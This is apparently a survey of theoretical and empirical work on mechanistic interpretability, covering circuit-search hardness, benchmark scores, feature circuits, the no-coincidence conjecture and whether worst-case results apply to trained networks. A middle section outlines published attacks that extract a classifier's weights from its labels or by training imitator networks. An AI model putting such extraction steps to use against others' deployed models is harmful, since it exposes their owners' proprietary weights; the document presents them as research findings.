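One pass through the components may not give a locally minimal circuit, because later removals can make an earlier component unnecessary. Suppose an output neuron is on when its total input is positive, and three neurons contribute 1, 1 and −1. Removing either of the first two lowers the total to zero, so the search keeps both. It then removes the third, which raises the total to 2. Now either of the remaining neurons could be removed, but the search has already tested them. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeating the pass until nothing changes always produces a locally minimal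 circuit. With 79,000 connections, repeating the pass could take about three billion tests.

Because ACDC tolerates a small change in the output at each step, a thousand removals that each change the output by 0.001 could together change it by 1. Sun also notes that the circuit ACDC finds can depend heavily on the threshold and on how the researcher measures performance.

### A breaking point in 17 tests

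A quasi-minimal circuit takes far fewer tests. If we remove the components one at a time, in any fixed order, some removal must turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one, because the full network is faithful and the empty one is not. Binary search finds such a point by testing the circuit with the first half of the list removed, then searching the second half if that circuit is faithful and the first half if it is not. For 79,000 connections, 17 tests are enough.

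For the six components in the order v₆ to v₁, the first test removes v₆, v₅ and v₄, and the circuit still works. The second also removes v₃, and the circuit breaks. The search therefore returns v₁, v₂ and v₃, with v₃ as the breaking point. This circuit is smaller than the five components left by removing one at a time, because the first test removed v₄ and v₅ together. In the opposite order, the first test removes v₁, v₂ and v₃, and the second removes only v₁. The circuit breaks both times, so the search returns all six components. Both results are quasi-minimal, so quasi-minimality guarantees very little about a circuit's size.

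Adolfi and colleagues argue that current heuristics are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the problems they prove hard, but finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input is easy. In their view, this explains why researchers get interesting results from circuits that can still contain many unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs. It also fits the way results vary between tasks and settings. The argument is about what such algorithms can guarantee, but a heuristic may do better on a particular network.

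Hadad and colleagues compared search methods in experiments on image networks. Binary search was the fastest but found larger circuits than removing components one at a time. The slowest method collected small blocking sets. With monotonicity, a faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each set, so even an incomplete collection gives a lower bound on the size of the minimum circuit. In some runs, the circuit found by removing components one at a time matched this bound in size, which proves that it was a minimum circuit.

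### Scores on a shared benchmark

Until recently, researchers usually tested each new method on tasks and measures they chose themselves. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) by Mueller and colleagues compares methods on the same four tasks. In the most studied task, a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The others are two-digit arithmetic, questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

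Each method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of several sizes from the top of the ranking. It patches everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt and calculates:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term measures how much more weight the model gives the right answer than the counterfactual one, and "empty" means every component is patched. A score of 1 means this difference is the same for the circuit as for the full model. The benchmark averages the distance from 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The table shows this average for some of the methods and models.

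| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Colours, Qwen 2.5 | Colours, Llama 3.1 | Harder science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
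| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Filtering by sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |

Surprisingly, exact patching does badly on Qwen, even though it takes by far the most compute. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method was so slow. They also point to the problem of scoring each connection separately. The input version of EAP-IG had the best results on average, but plain attribution patching did better than either version of EAP-IG on the harder science questions.

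The last two rows come from a 2025 competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another recalculated each connection's score on different samples of the data and dropped connections whose score changed sign. Both slightly improved some of the best results, but the second method did much worse than attribution patching on the colour questions for Llama.

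These scores barely reflect how methods perform on very small circuits. They average over all circuit sizes, from no connections to the whole network, so circuits with less than 1% of the connections get only 1% of the weight. A method that failed completely on those circuits and was perfect on all larger ones would still score about 0.01. In Gemma 2 2B, 1% is about 790 connections, which is already a lot for a person to understand.

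A second measure averages faithfulness itself, so higher is better and there is no penalty for exceeding 1. The combined method scored 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 small, which means that its circuits shifted the preference towards the right answer, on average, more than twice as far as the full model does. The circuits seem to leave out components that weaken the full model's preference for the right answer. Such circuits are useful for finding what helps with a task, but they do not describe how the whole model behaves.

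*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, a variant of attribution patching that calculates the slopes differently. On Llama 3.1, RelP came closer to the full model than all the original MIB methods on three tasks and ranked second on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces a method that accounts for interactions between components. Over twelve combinations of model and task, its average distance from the full model was about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for a rival method, MAttr, whose circuits overshot. The new method selects whole components instead of connections, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

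### Published circuits and built-in circuits

A faithful circuit can contain unnecessary parts, or leave out parts that also contribute. Claudia Shi and colleagues designed statistical tests for these problems in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They tested whether a circuit performs as well as the model, whether the rest of the model carries information about the task, and whether every connection in the circuit is needed. Circuits that researchers had built into artificial models met these criteria, while published circuits from trained language models met them to varying degrees. Adolfi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that current searches find circuits with unnecessary parts.

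Some researchers instead judge a method by whether it finds the circuit that people had already worked out by hand. On GPT-2 small, the method in *IBCircuit* (2026) recovered the known circuit for the name task better than earlier methods, but ACDC did better on a number-comparison task. This test can also penalize a method for finding a correct component that people had missed.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method gives a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. The InterpBench collection avoids this problem by starting from known programs. A compiler turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A second transformer then learns to perform the same computation with the same circuit, but with weights more like an ordinary model's. When the paper applied this second step to 30 new cases, only 8 passed the check that the trained model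 reproduced the original.

Yin and colleagues compared three methods on 17 InterpBench models. The errors in the table are connections that a method missed or wrongly included.

| Method | Average errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 34 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49 seconds |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16 seconds |

About four-fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were missed connections. A version that allows nonlinear relationships made slightly fewer errors, 2.84 on average, but took almost four times as long. In these small models, then, regression loses little accuracy, and a linear approximation seems to be enough.

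MIB also includes a model with a known circuit for the name task. A method's score on this model is the chance that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside the circuit, so guessing would score about 0.5. The activation version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, while exact patching scored 0.28.

### One task, many circuits

A search also depends on which prompts the researcher groups as one task. Sun divided addition into 64 smaller tasks by the number of digits in each addend, from one to eight, and scored all the connections of Gemma 2 2B separately for each task. No two tasks gave the same ranking of connections. The rankings formed about five groups, including one for addends of equal length and one for problems with a longer first addend.

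The groups corresponded to differences in the model's performance. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change their sum, but it sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A circuit found using problems with short numbers may therefore poorly explain how the model adds long ones. Averaging over all 64 tasks to get a single ranking would hide these differences.

### Eighty-five circuits for a function of two inputs

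The six-component network has 64 subsets, of which 16 always give the right output. Picking subsets at random would therefore turn up a faithful one in about four tries. Five of the 16 are minimal, and they do not all give the same explanation. The circuit of v₁ copies x₂, while the circuit of v₂ and v₄ combines x₁ with a check for whether exactly one input is on. As in the friendship network, redundancy makes it easy to find a circuit but hard to single out one as the explanation.

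Trained networks can have this problem too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that performed the task perfectly.

They also counted the ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. For example, neuron A in the three-neuron network has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. Treating anything above 0 as "on" makes it an OR gate, and treating only 2 as "on" makes it an AND gate. Only the OR interpretation works in that network, because if A and B were both AND gates, they would be off for both (0, 0) and (1, 0), even though the network's output differs between those inputs. Many more interpretations passed this kind of check in the trained network, where the 85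 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, choosing two logical formulas for the task and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps, even when activations were changed. They found 159 ways to match the formulas to the network, and both formulas had perfect matches. So intervening on the network did not settle which algorithm it uses, although intervention usually gives stronger evidence than observation.

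The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused, but this effect levelled off after four functions.

These counts overstate how many different algorithms there are. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the circuits probably overlap. But they may also have missed some explanations, because they considered only interpretations in which each gate is a single neuron and skipped the least sparse circuits in the larger networks.

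Nobody can list all the circuits of a large network, but researchers can show that there are many. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with about 117,000 weights to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They isolated its last few layers, which have only ten neurons, and found 3,209 circuits there that worked on the training images. Each of these can be combined with any working circuit in the earlier layers, so if the earlier layers contain even one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

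In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues could not single out one circuit by choosing the smallest. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. The choice between circuits may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, since any of them could work, but it matters more to someone who wants to know which computation the network actually performs.

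### Circuits made of learned features

Attention heads and MLP layers each do many different things, so a list of them may explain little. Researchers therefore also build circuits from learned features, often using transcoders. Shi and colleagues explain that transcoders predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and so reconstruct the layer's computation instead of its activations.

In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to build attribution graphs, each of which traces how a model reaches its output on one prompt. The method has four steps:

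1. Replace the MLP layers with transcoders, and add back the residual, so that the output is exactly the same as the original model's on this prompt.
2. Fix the attention patterns (how much each token attends to the others) at their values for this prompt, along with the factors that the model uses to rescale activations. The path from one feature to the next is then linear.
3. Multiply each active feature's value by the strength of its path to each later feature. This gives its contribution to that feature.
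4. Work backwards from the output and keep only the features and connections that contribute most.

For example, suppose a feature for "Texas" has the value 3 and a path of strength 0.5 to a feature for "Austin". The "Texas" feature then contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the "Austin" feature. If the "Austin" feature's total is 2, the other 0.5 comes from other features, the tokens themselves or the residual.

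Unlike the effects of patching A and B in the three-neuron network, the contributions add up exactly, but only because the method holds constant everything that would make them interact. The graph therefore doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens, nor does it explain the part of the output that comes through the residual. Ameisen and colleagues used a replacement score to measure the share of the influence from prompt to output that passes through features alone. They got better results with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, than with separate transcoders for each layer. When Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they estimated that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

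An attribution graph covers one prompt, but CircuitLasso can find a single feature circuit for a whole dataset. With large dictionaries, it has many possible connections to consider, since two layers with 73,728 features each have about 5.4 billion pairs between them. Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 small using grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and traced a feature for words ending in "-self" through five layers.

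The circuit also included a link between hunger and "-self" words, which Yin and colleagues consider spurious. It probably arose because the two often occurred in the same sentences. Another path led from a feature for eating to one for hunger, the reverse of what a person would expect. The regression assumes that influence runs from earlier layers to later ones, which is true of the network's computation but need not match cause and effect in the world.

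Even an imperfect feature circuit can be useful. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were correlated. They used CircuitLasso to find the features the classifier relied on, identified the gender-related ones by hand, and set those to zero. After retraining on the remaining features of Gemma 2 9B, the classifier was 96.9% accurate on data without the correlation, compared with 96.0% for a method based on patching. Finding the features took under two minutes, compared with fifteen for the patching method, not counting the time people spent interpreting them.

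It is still unclear whether learned features are better building blocks than neurons. Another part of MIB tests how well methods find where a model represents a given intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in an addition. SAE features did no better than neurons on this test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that circuits made of neurons can also be small. Such circuits would need no dictionary and so would leave no residual from one, but a polysemantic neuron would still be hard to describe.

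## If every weight is known, must an efficient explanation exist?

The searches described so far assume that a short explanation exists. The hardness theorems limit how quickly a search can find one, but some networks might not have one. Results about learning and extracting networks often come up in this debate, although they concern different tasks.

| Task | What the researcher has | What the researcher wants |
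|---|---|---|
| Learning | Examples of inputs with the network's outputs | Any function that gives nearly the same outputs |
| Extraction | The network's outputs on inputs of the researcher's choice | The weights |
| Explanation | All the weights | An account of how they produce the behaviour |

### Learning from examples

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that learning can be infeasible for ReLU networks with only two hidden layers. The learner sees random inputs from a normal distribution and the network's exact outputs. It only has to find a function with a small average squared error, not recover the weights.

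The proof assumes that a problem called learning with rounding (LWR) is hard. Suppose someone has a secret list of 300 whole numbers from 0 to 999. They take a public list of 300 random numbers, multiply each by the matching secret number, add up the products, and keep the last three digits of the total. They round this result by publishing only its first digit, and repeat the process with many public lists. Nobody knows a fast way to recover the secret list from these rounded results. If the person published all three digits, linear algebra would reveal the list from a few hundred examples.

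A network with one hidden layer can compute such rounded values from discrete inputs. To make the inputs continuous, Chen and colleagues improved a technique that Daniely and Vardi published in 2021. For on–off inputs, it works like this:

1. Take an example with on–off inputs and its label.
2. Replace each "on" with a random positive number and each "off" with a random negative one.
3. Keep the label, unless one of the numbers is very close to zero, in which case reduce the label towards 0.

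The third step is necessary because a ReLU network's output cannot jump from one value to another as an input crosses zero. None of the steps uses the secret, so anyone can turn LWR examples into training data for a network with two hidden layers. A fast algorithm for learning such networks would therefore break LWR.

LWR is an unproven assumption, and in 2026 AI systems found weaknesses in several kinds of cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. This is mildly reassuring because some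 of those standards rely on close relatives of LWR, but neither announcement establishes whether LWR itself is still secure.

Chen and colleagues also proved a result that needs no assumption but covers fewer algorithms. It applies to methods that use only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. Almost all known methods with proven guarantees for learning networks are of this kind. To learn networks with two hidden layers, such methods need either more than polynomially many averages or unrealistically precise ones.

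If the learner can choose the inputs, a known algorithm can efficiently learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer. But Chen and colleagues prove that for some larger fixed number of layers, learning is infeasible even with chosen inputs if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds (decisional Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors).

### Extracting weights from labels

Extracting a network's weights seems harder than learning the function it computes, because anyone who has the weights can compute the function. Even so, attackers have extracted the weights of fairly large networks.

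The three-neuron network shows how this is possible. Suppose an outsider can enter any two numbers and see the exact output. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ + x₂ increases from 0 to 1, then starts to fall because neuron B has switched on. A ReLU network is linear except where a neuron switches on or off, so each change of slope gives information about one neuron's weights.

A network that reveals only a label, such as "dog" or "car", gives away much less. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, nevertheless found a way to extract the weights:

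1. Find an input where the label changes.
2. Move along the boundary between the two labels. The boundary is flat until a neuron switches on or off, and there it bends.
3. Use the bends to calculate each neuron's weights, up to a constant factor.
4. Work out on which side of its switching point each neuron is active.
5. Repeat for the next layer.

Carlini and colleagues used this attack to extract 935,370 parameters from an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. The attack ran on an ordinary multi-core server with a graphics chip. The best earlier attack of this kind would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps. They describe both the number of queries and the running time as polynomial.

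The attack cannot recover a neuron that never affects the shape of the boundary. If an attacker could see only whether the three-neuron network's output was above 0.5, the boundaries would be the parallel lines x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, which have no bends to find. Carlini and colleagues consider failures unlikely in normally trained networks, but someone could design a network to resist the attack. The attack is therefore compatible with the theorem of Chen and colleagues, who proved only that some networks are infeasible to learn from queries.

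Another approach is to train a second network to imitate the first. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025), Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues used imitators with four times as many hidden neurons as the original. When the imitation is perfect, several of the imitator's neurons are copies of the same original neuron, and merging the copies recovers the weights.

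For a network with 512 neurons in one hidden layer, imitating its outputs on 60,000 images of digits did not recover its weights. The imitator matched the outputs closely on those images but did badly on pictures of clothes. Adding versions of the images with every pixel made randomly lighter, or every pixel made randomly darker, allowed almost exact recovery of the weights.

Beiser and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Ito, Miura and Todo that questions whether extraction from labels really takes polynomial time.

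### Hard to learn, easy to explain

Anyone who downloads a model's weights does not need to learn or extract the model, but still has to explain it. The difficulty of one of these tasks does not determine the difficulty of the others.

If the assumption holds, the LWR network is infeasible to learn from examples because the learner doesn't know the secret. But the weights contain the secret, so someone who has them can explain in one sentence that the network multiplies the inputs by the secret numbers, adds them up and rounds the result.

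By contrast, two examples fully show the behavior of the friendship network in Adolfi and colleagues' proof, but finding that network's smallest circuit is NP-hard.

### Rice's theorem and finite networks

Some limits apply to analysing any program, even when its full source code is known. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do.

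For example, suppose we had an algorithm that could determine, for every program, whether it ever prints "7". To find out whether a program ever stops, we could delete its print instructions, make it print "7" just before stopping, and run the algorithm on the modified program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether a program stops for all programs.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) applies Rice's theorem to neural networks. Under its definition, someone who has reverse-engineered a network can use a summary of limited length to find the smallest set of changes inside the network that would produce a desired behaviour. The length limit rules out storing the answer for every possible change.

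Their networks run for any number of steps and can feed activations back into earlier neurons. If each neuron can also take infinitely many values, such as any fraction, these networks can simulate any computer program. Reverse-engineering is then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every network, even if the summary can be any length. The proof covers networks that may already have the desired behaviour. For those that do, the right answer is "no changes". A method that always gave the right answer would therefore also decide which networks have the behaviour, which Rice's theorem rules out.

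Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, so each neuron can take only finitely many values. Gurushankar and Grover prove that such a network is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. A computer could in principle go through all the states, so the question is decidable. But a network with 300 neurons and 8 bits per activation has 256³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁷²².

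A regular structure can make this search unnecessary. One of Gurushankar and Grover's examples is a fast Fourier transform network built from repeated pairs of connections. Suppose we want to change a particular group of outputs by changing one neuron. If the group has eight outputs, we start at any of them and go back three layers, since 2³ = 8. One test then shows whether changing the neuron we reach is enough. If the size of the group is not a power of two, no single change will work.

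Some networks have no structure visible from outside, and cryptography implies that some can have behaviour that no efficient inspection can detect.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

*A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, an AI research organisation, describes a more hopeful possibility. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one.

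A proof does not always give a good reason why a statement is true. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) uses the example of a hypothetical thousand-digit counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking every possible pair of primes would prove that the conjecture fails for that number, but would not give a good reason why.

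The Center's version is about reversible circuits, which are logical circuits that never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit C has 3n on–off inputs and 3n outputs. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V such that:

- for every reversible circuit C with property P, there is a string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1
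- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no string π for which V(C, π) = 1

The string π gives the reason a circuit has the property, and V checks it. For n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We would expect about a million such outputs, and the chance of having none, as the property requires, is about 10^(−455,000). The Center suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n small gates, which gives at most 10^(70,000) different circuits for n = 20. We would therefore not expect even one of these circuits to have the property by luck.

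Some circuits do have property P, however. A circuit that flips every bit of its input changes a string ending in 20 zeros into one ending in 20 ones. This is a simple reason for the circuit to have P, and π could encode it. According to the conjecture, every circuit with P has it for a reason that V can check.

Each part of the statement is needed. V comes first because the same algorithm must work for all circuits, although π can differ for each one. If π could be exponentially long, it could list the outputs for all 1.1 trillion inputs. The first condition prevents V from rejecting everything, and the second prevents it from accepting everything.

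### Why 99% of circuits?

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every "for all" question in coNP would then have a short proof when the answer is "yes", which neither the Center nor most complexity theorists believe.

The connection comes from a reduction. To determine whether a logical formula is impossible to satisfy, we build a circuit with three groups of n wires that flips the bits in the last group unless the values on the first group make the formula true. An input ending in n zeros keeps those zeros only if its first group satisfies the formula, so the circuit has property P exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. If V accepted exactly the circuits with property P, π would be a short proof that the formula has no solution.

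Allowing exceptions makes V's task easier. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n wires unchanged and shuffles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the shuffled part end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The circuit therefore has about a 37% chance of satisfying property P by coincidence. V must accept the circuits that satisfy P but may be unable to tell them apart from the rest. Under the 99% rule, V can accept every circuit of this kind, because random circuits hardly ever leave a third of their wires unchanged.

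The exact percentage in the conjecture probably doesn't matter. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its author suspects that the exceptions could be an exponentially small share of circuits. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

### A reason that nobody can find

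The conjecture is only that π exists, not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. Similarly, a group of 300 mutual friends can exist on Facebook without anyone being able to find it. So even if every surprising behaviour of a network had a short, checkable reason, finding that reason could still be infeasible.

The conjecture also concerns one property of logical circuits, and applies to trained networks only by analogy. A trained network has a much lower loss than one with random weights, and the Alignment Research Center finds this surprising and thinks there should be a reason for it. The reason need not be one a person could understand. The Center wants to use such explanations in calculations, for instance to detect when a model produces an output for an unusual reason, or to estimate how often it will fail in rare situations.

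### Objections and evidence

The conjecture's author says that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. One critic in the discussion points out that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and sees no reason why surprising statements should be different. The author replies that π can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof, since V only has to separate circuits that might have property P from random ones. The critic doubts that this helps, because any system of heuristic arguments would have limits of its own.

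The same critic argues that most mathematical facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. For example, some programs stop after exactly 100 steps for no deeper reason. The reply is that the conjecture does not cover ordinary coincidences. If a pattern has a 1% chance of appearing in each of 1,024 cases, about ten will show it by luck and need no explanation. Property P is so unlikely that, for large enough circuits, luck should not produce even one example among all circuits of a given size.

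Another objection is that such an explanation may not be useful. Much of a language model's low loss could come from memorised facts, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The author agrees that an explanation would have to include these facts. It could then be very long and still give little evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

The evidence in favour is limited. The Center found that small reversible circuits with property P have very obvious structure, but large ones may not. It had earlier proved a similar statement about networks of points and lines that contain far more triangles than would be expected by chance, but it considers this result relatively uninteresting because the setting is too simple.

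As of December 2026, there appears to be no proof or refutation of the conjecture. Refuting it by example could be difficult, because a proof that a whole family of circuits has property P could serve as π for every circuit in the family, so the family would not be a counterexample. A less direct refutation is still possible. The Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *A computational no-coincidence principle* mentions that the Center formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for some time.

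### Ten weights explained, 432 not

The Alignment Research Center has also tried to explain trained networks, starting with extremely small ones. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The models it has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

| Parameters | Neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | How well the Center understands it |
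|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

For the Center, explaining a model means estimating its accuracy from its weights, without relying on test examples. Unlike a compact proof, the estimate needs no worst-case guarantee, but it should be at least as accurate as one made by testing the model on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

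The smallest model can be understood through an idealised version that the Center built by hand. After reading the numbers a and b, its two neurons have these activations:

- neuron 1 = ReLU(b − a)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(a − b)

The score for the first position is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. For the list 3, 5, the neurons' activations are 2 and 0, so the scores are 2 and −2, and the model correctly chooses the first position. The trained model works in nearly the same way, but for some inputs the weights it gives a and b differ by about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes when the two numbers are almost equal. From this, the Center calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to be as precise.

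The Center also measures how much an explanation leaves to chance by adding up, in bits, how surprising each observation about the weights is. The total for this explanation is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between pairs of numbers, and 22 for two pairs that are almost equal. The Center considers a model fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model. It seems plausible that this model meets that standard.

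This analysis checked each region of inputs where the model is linear. The number of these regions grows exponentially with depth, so the Center needed approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-parameter model. Its estimate was then roughly as efficient as random testing.

In the 432-parameter model, the Center found several neurons with clear roles. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds it. After the list 1, 4, 2, 6, for example, their activations are about 4 and 2. Other neurons help calculate the largest number when one entry is left out. This is useful because leaving out an entry lowers the maximum only if that entry was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number.

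These observations were enough to build a 22-neuron model by hand with 99% accuracy, but not to explain the trained model. Eleven of its 16 neurons remained largely unexplained, most of them with many connections, and small errors in the approximations mattered more as the analysis went on. The Center would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random testing does. Volunteers have since described more of its neurons, partly from observed activations, but no such estimate appears to exist yet.

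Random weights are easier to handle. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calculates how an approximate probability distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any particular input. For wide networks with random weights, this gives significantly better estimates than testing the network on random inputs.

This calculation does not yet account for the structure that training creates in the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained two-layer MLPs, but the Center is still working on a general extension. One idea in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* is to give the estimator advice, much like the string π, that describes the structure in the trained weights so that it can treat the rest as random.

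## Do worst-case results apply to networks that were trained?

The hardness theorems about circuits show that, unless P equals NP, every fast search method fails on some network. That network may be one that nobody would train, and researchers disagree about how much the theorems matter in practice.

### Networks built to be hard

The hard cases in the proofs are networks built from puzzles about friendships or help-desk staff, whereas training only adjusts weights to lower a loss. The friendship network copies its input, but it has a separate neuron for each of 100 million friendships. Training a network to copy its input seems unlikely to produce that structure.

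Satisfiability shows how large the gap between the worst case and ordinary cases can be. It is NP-complete, but SAT solvers routinely solve formulas with a million variables from chip design and software verification. A formula of similar size can encode the factoring of a 600-digit number, and no solver can solve it. Neither the number of variables nor the NP-completeness result distinguishes the easy formulas from the hard one. Optimists expect trained networks to resemble the formulas from chip design.

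Some direct evidence supports the optimistic view. Hadad and colleagues proved that some of the circuits they found in image networks were minimum circuits, although the networks were small.

### Do hard tasks leave only a few solutions?

Optimists can also argue that training favours simple, modular solutions. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a related idea in neuroscience, called the contravariance principle. It says that, for networks of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. For example, far fewer networks can sort photographs into 1,000 categories than can tell a circle from a square on a plain background. If the principle applied to language models, a mechanism found in one model would often be found in others.

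We can call one task harder than another if every network that solves the first also solves the second. Harder tasks then have fewer solutions by definition, but even a small set of solutions can contain two very different networks.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the missing step in *Contravariance Theory*. Suppose a linear map, plus a constant, turns the inputs to one network's ReLUs at some layer into the other network's, and a second such map does the same at the next layer. Then every neuron whose ReLU makes a difference to the task must match a single neuron in the other network, up to scale. This is because a ReLU creates a kink at the point where its neuron switches on, and a linear map cannot remove a kink.

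For example, suppose the inputs of the three-neuron network can take any value from 0 to 1. Neuron B creates a kink along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, so any network that matches this one at both layers must also have a neuron that switches on along that line. The theorem does not cover neuron A, because neuron A's total is never negative on these inputs and its ReLU leaves the total unchanged.

The guarantee depends on how many neurons the task needs. If the task needs at least 30 working ReLUs, the theorem guarantees a match for every neuron in a layer of 30, but for only 1% of the neurons in a layer of 3,000.

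Yamins and Nayebi also prove that agreement at the last layer spreads back through the earlier layers, one at a time. This requires minimal networks, whose layers contain no redundant neurons, and it requires training to avoid a set of rare, exceptional weights. They leave the testing of both assumptions to future work. In transformers, the matching holds inside MLP and attention layers but not in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. (The name has nothing to do with an SAE's residual.)

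Experiments on small networks give the principle mixed support. The 151 transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest number all did so in the same way, but Méloux and colleagues found many competing explanations inside a single network. Training on more functions reduced the number of explanations, as the principle predicts, but only up to a point.

If every training run produced the same network, researchers would have only one network to search, but finding its smallest circuit could still be as hard as finding a clique in a graph.

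### The case for assuming the worst

Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is appropriate because so little is known about the problem. It shows which questions a fast method can answer without extra assumptions. Anyone who expects trained networks to be easier to reverse-engineer is assuming something about their structure, and has to state that assumption before it can support a guarantee.

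Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against this, because heuristic searches give unreliable results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a further problem, that the circuits EAP-IG finds change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. We would expect such results from fast methods applied to an intractable problem. Complexity theorists have proved limits on how well heuristics can do on such problems, and Adolfi and colleagues think people often underestimate these limits.

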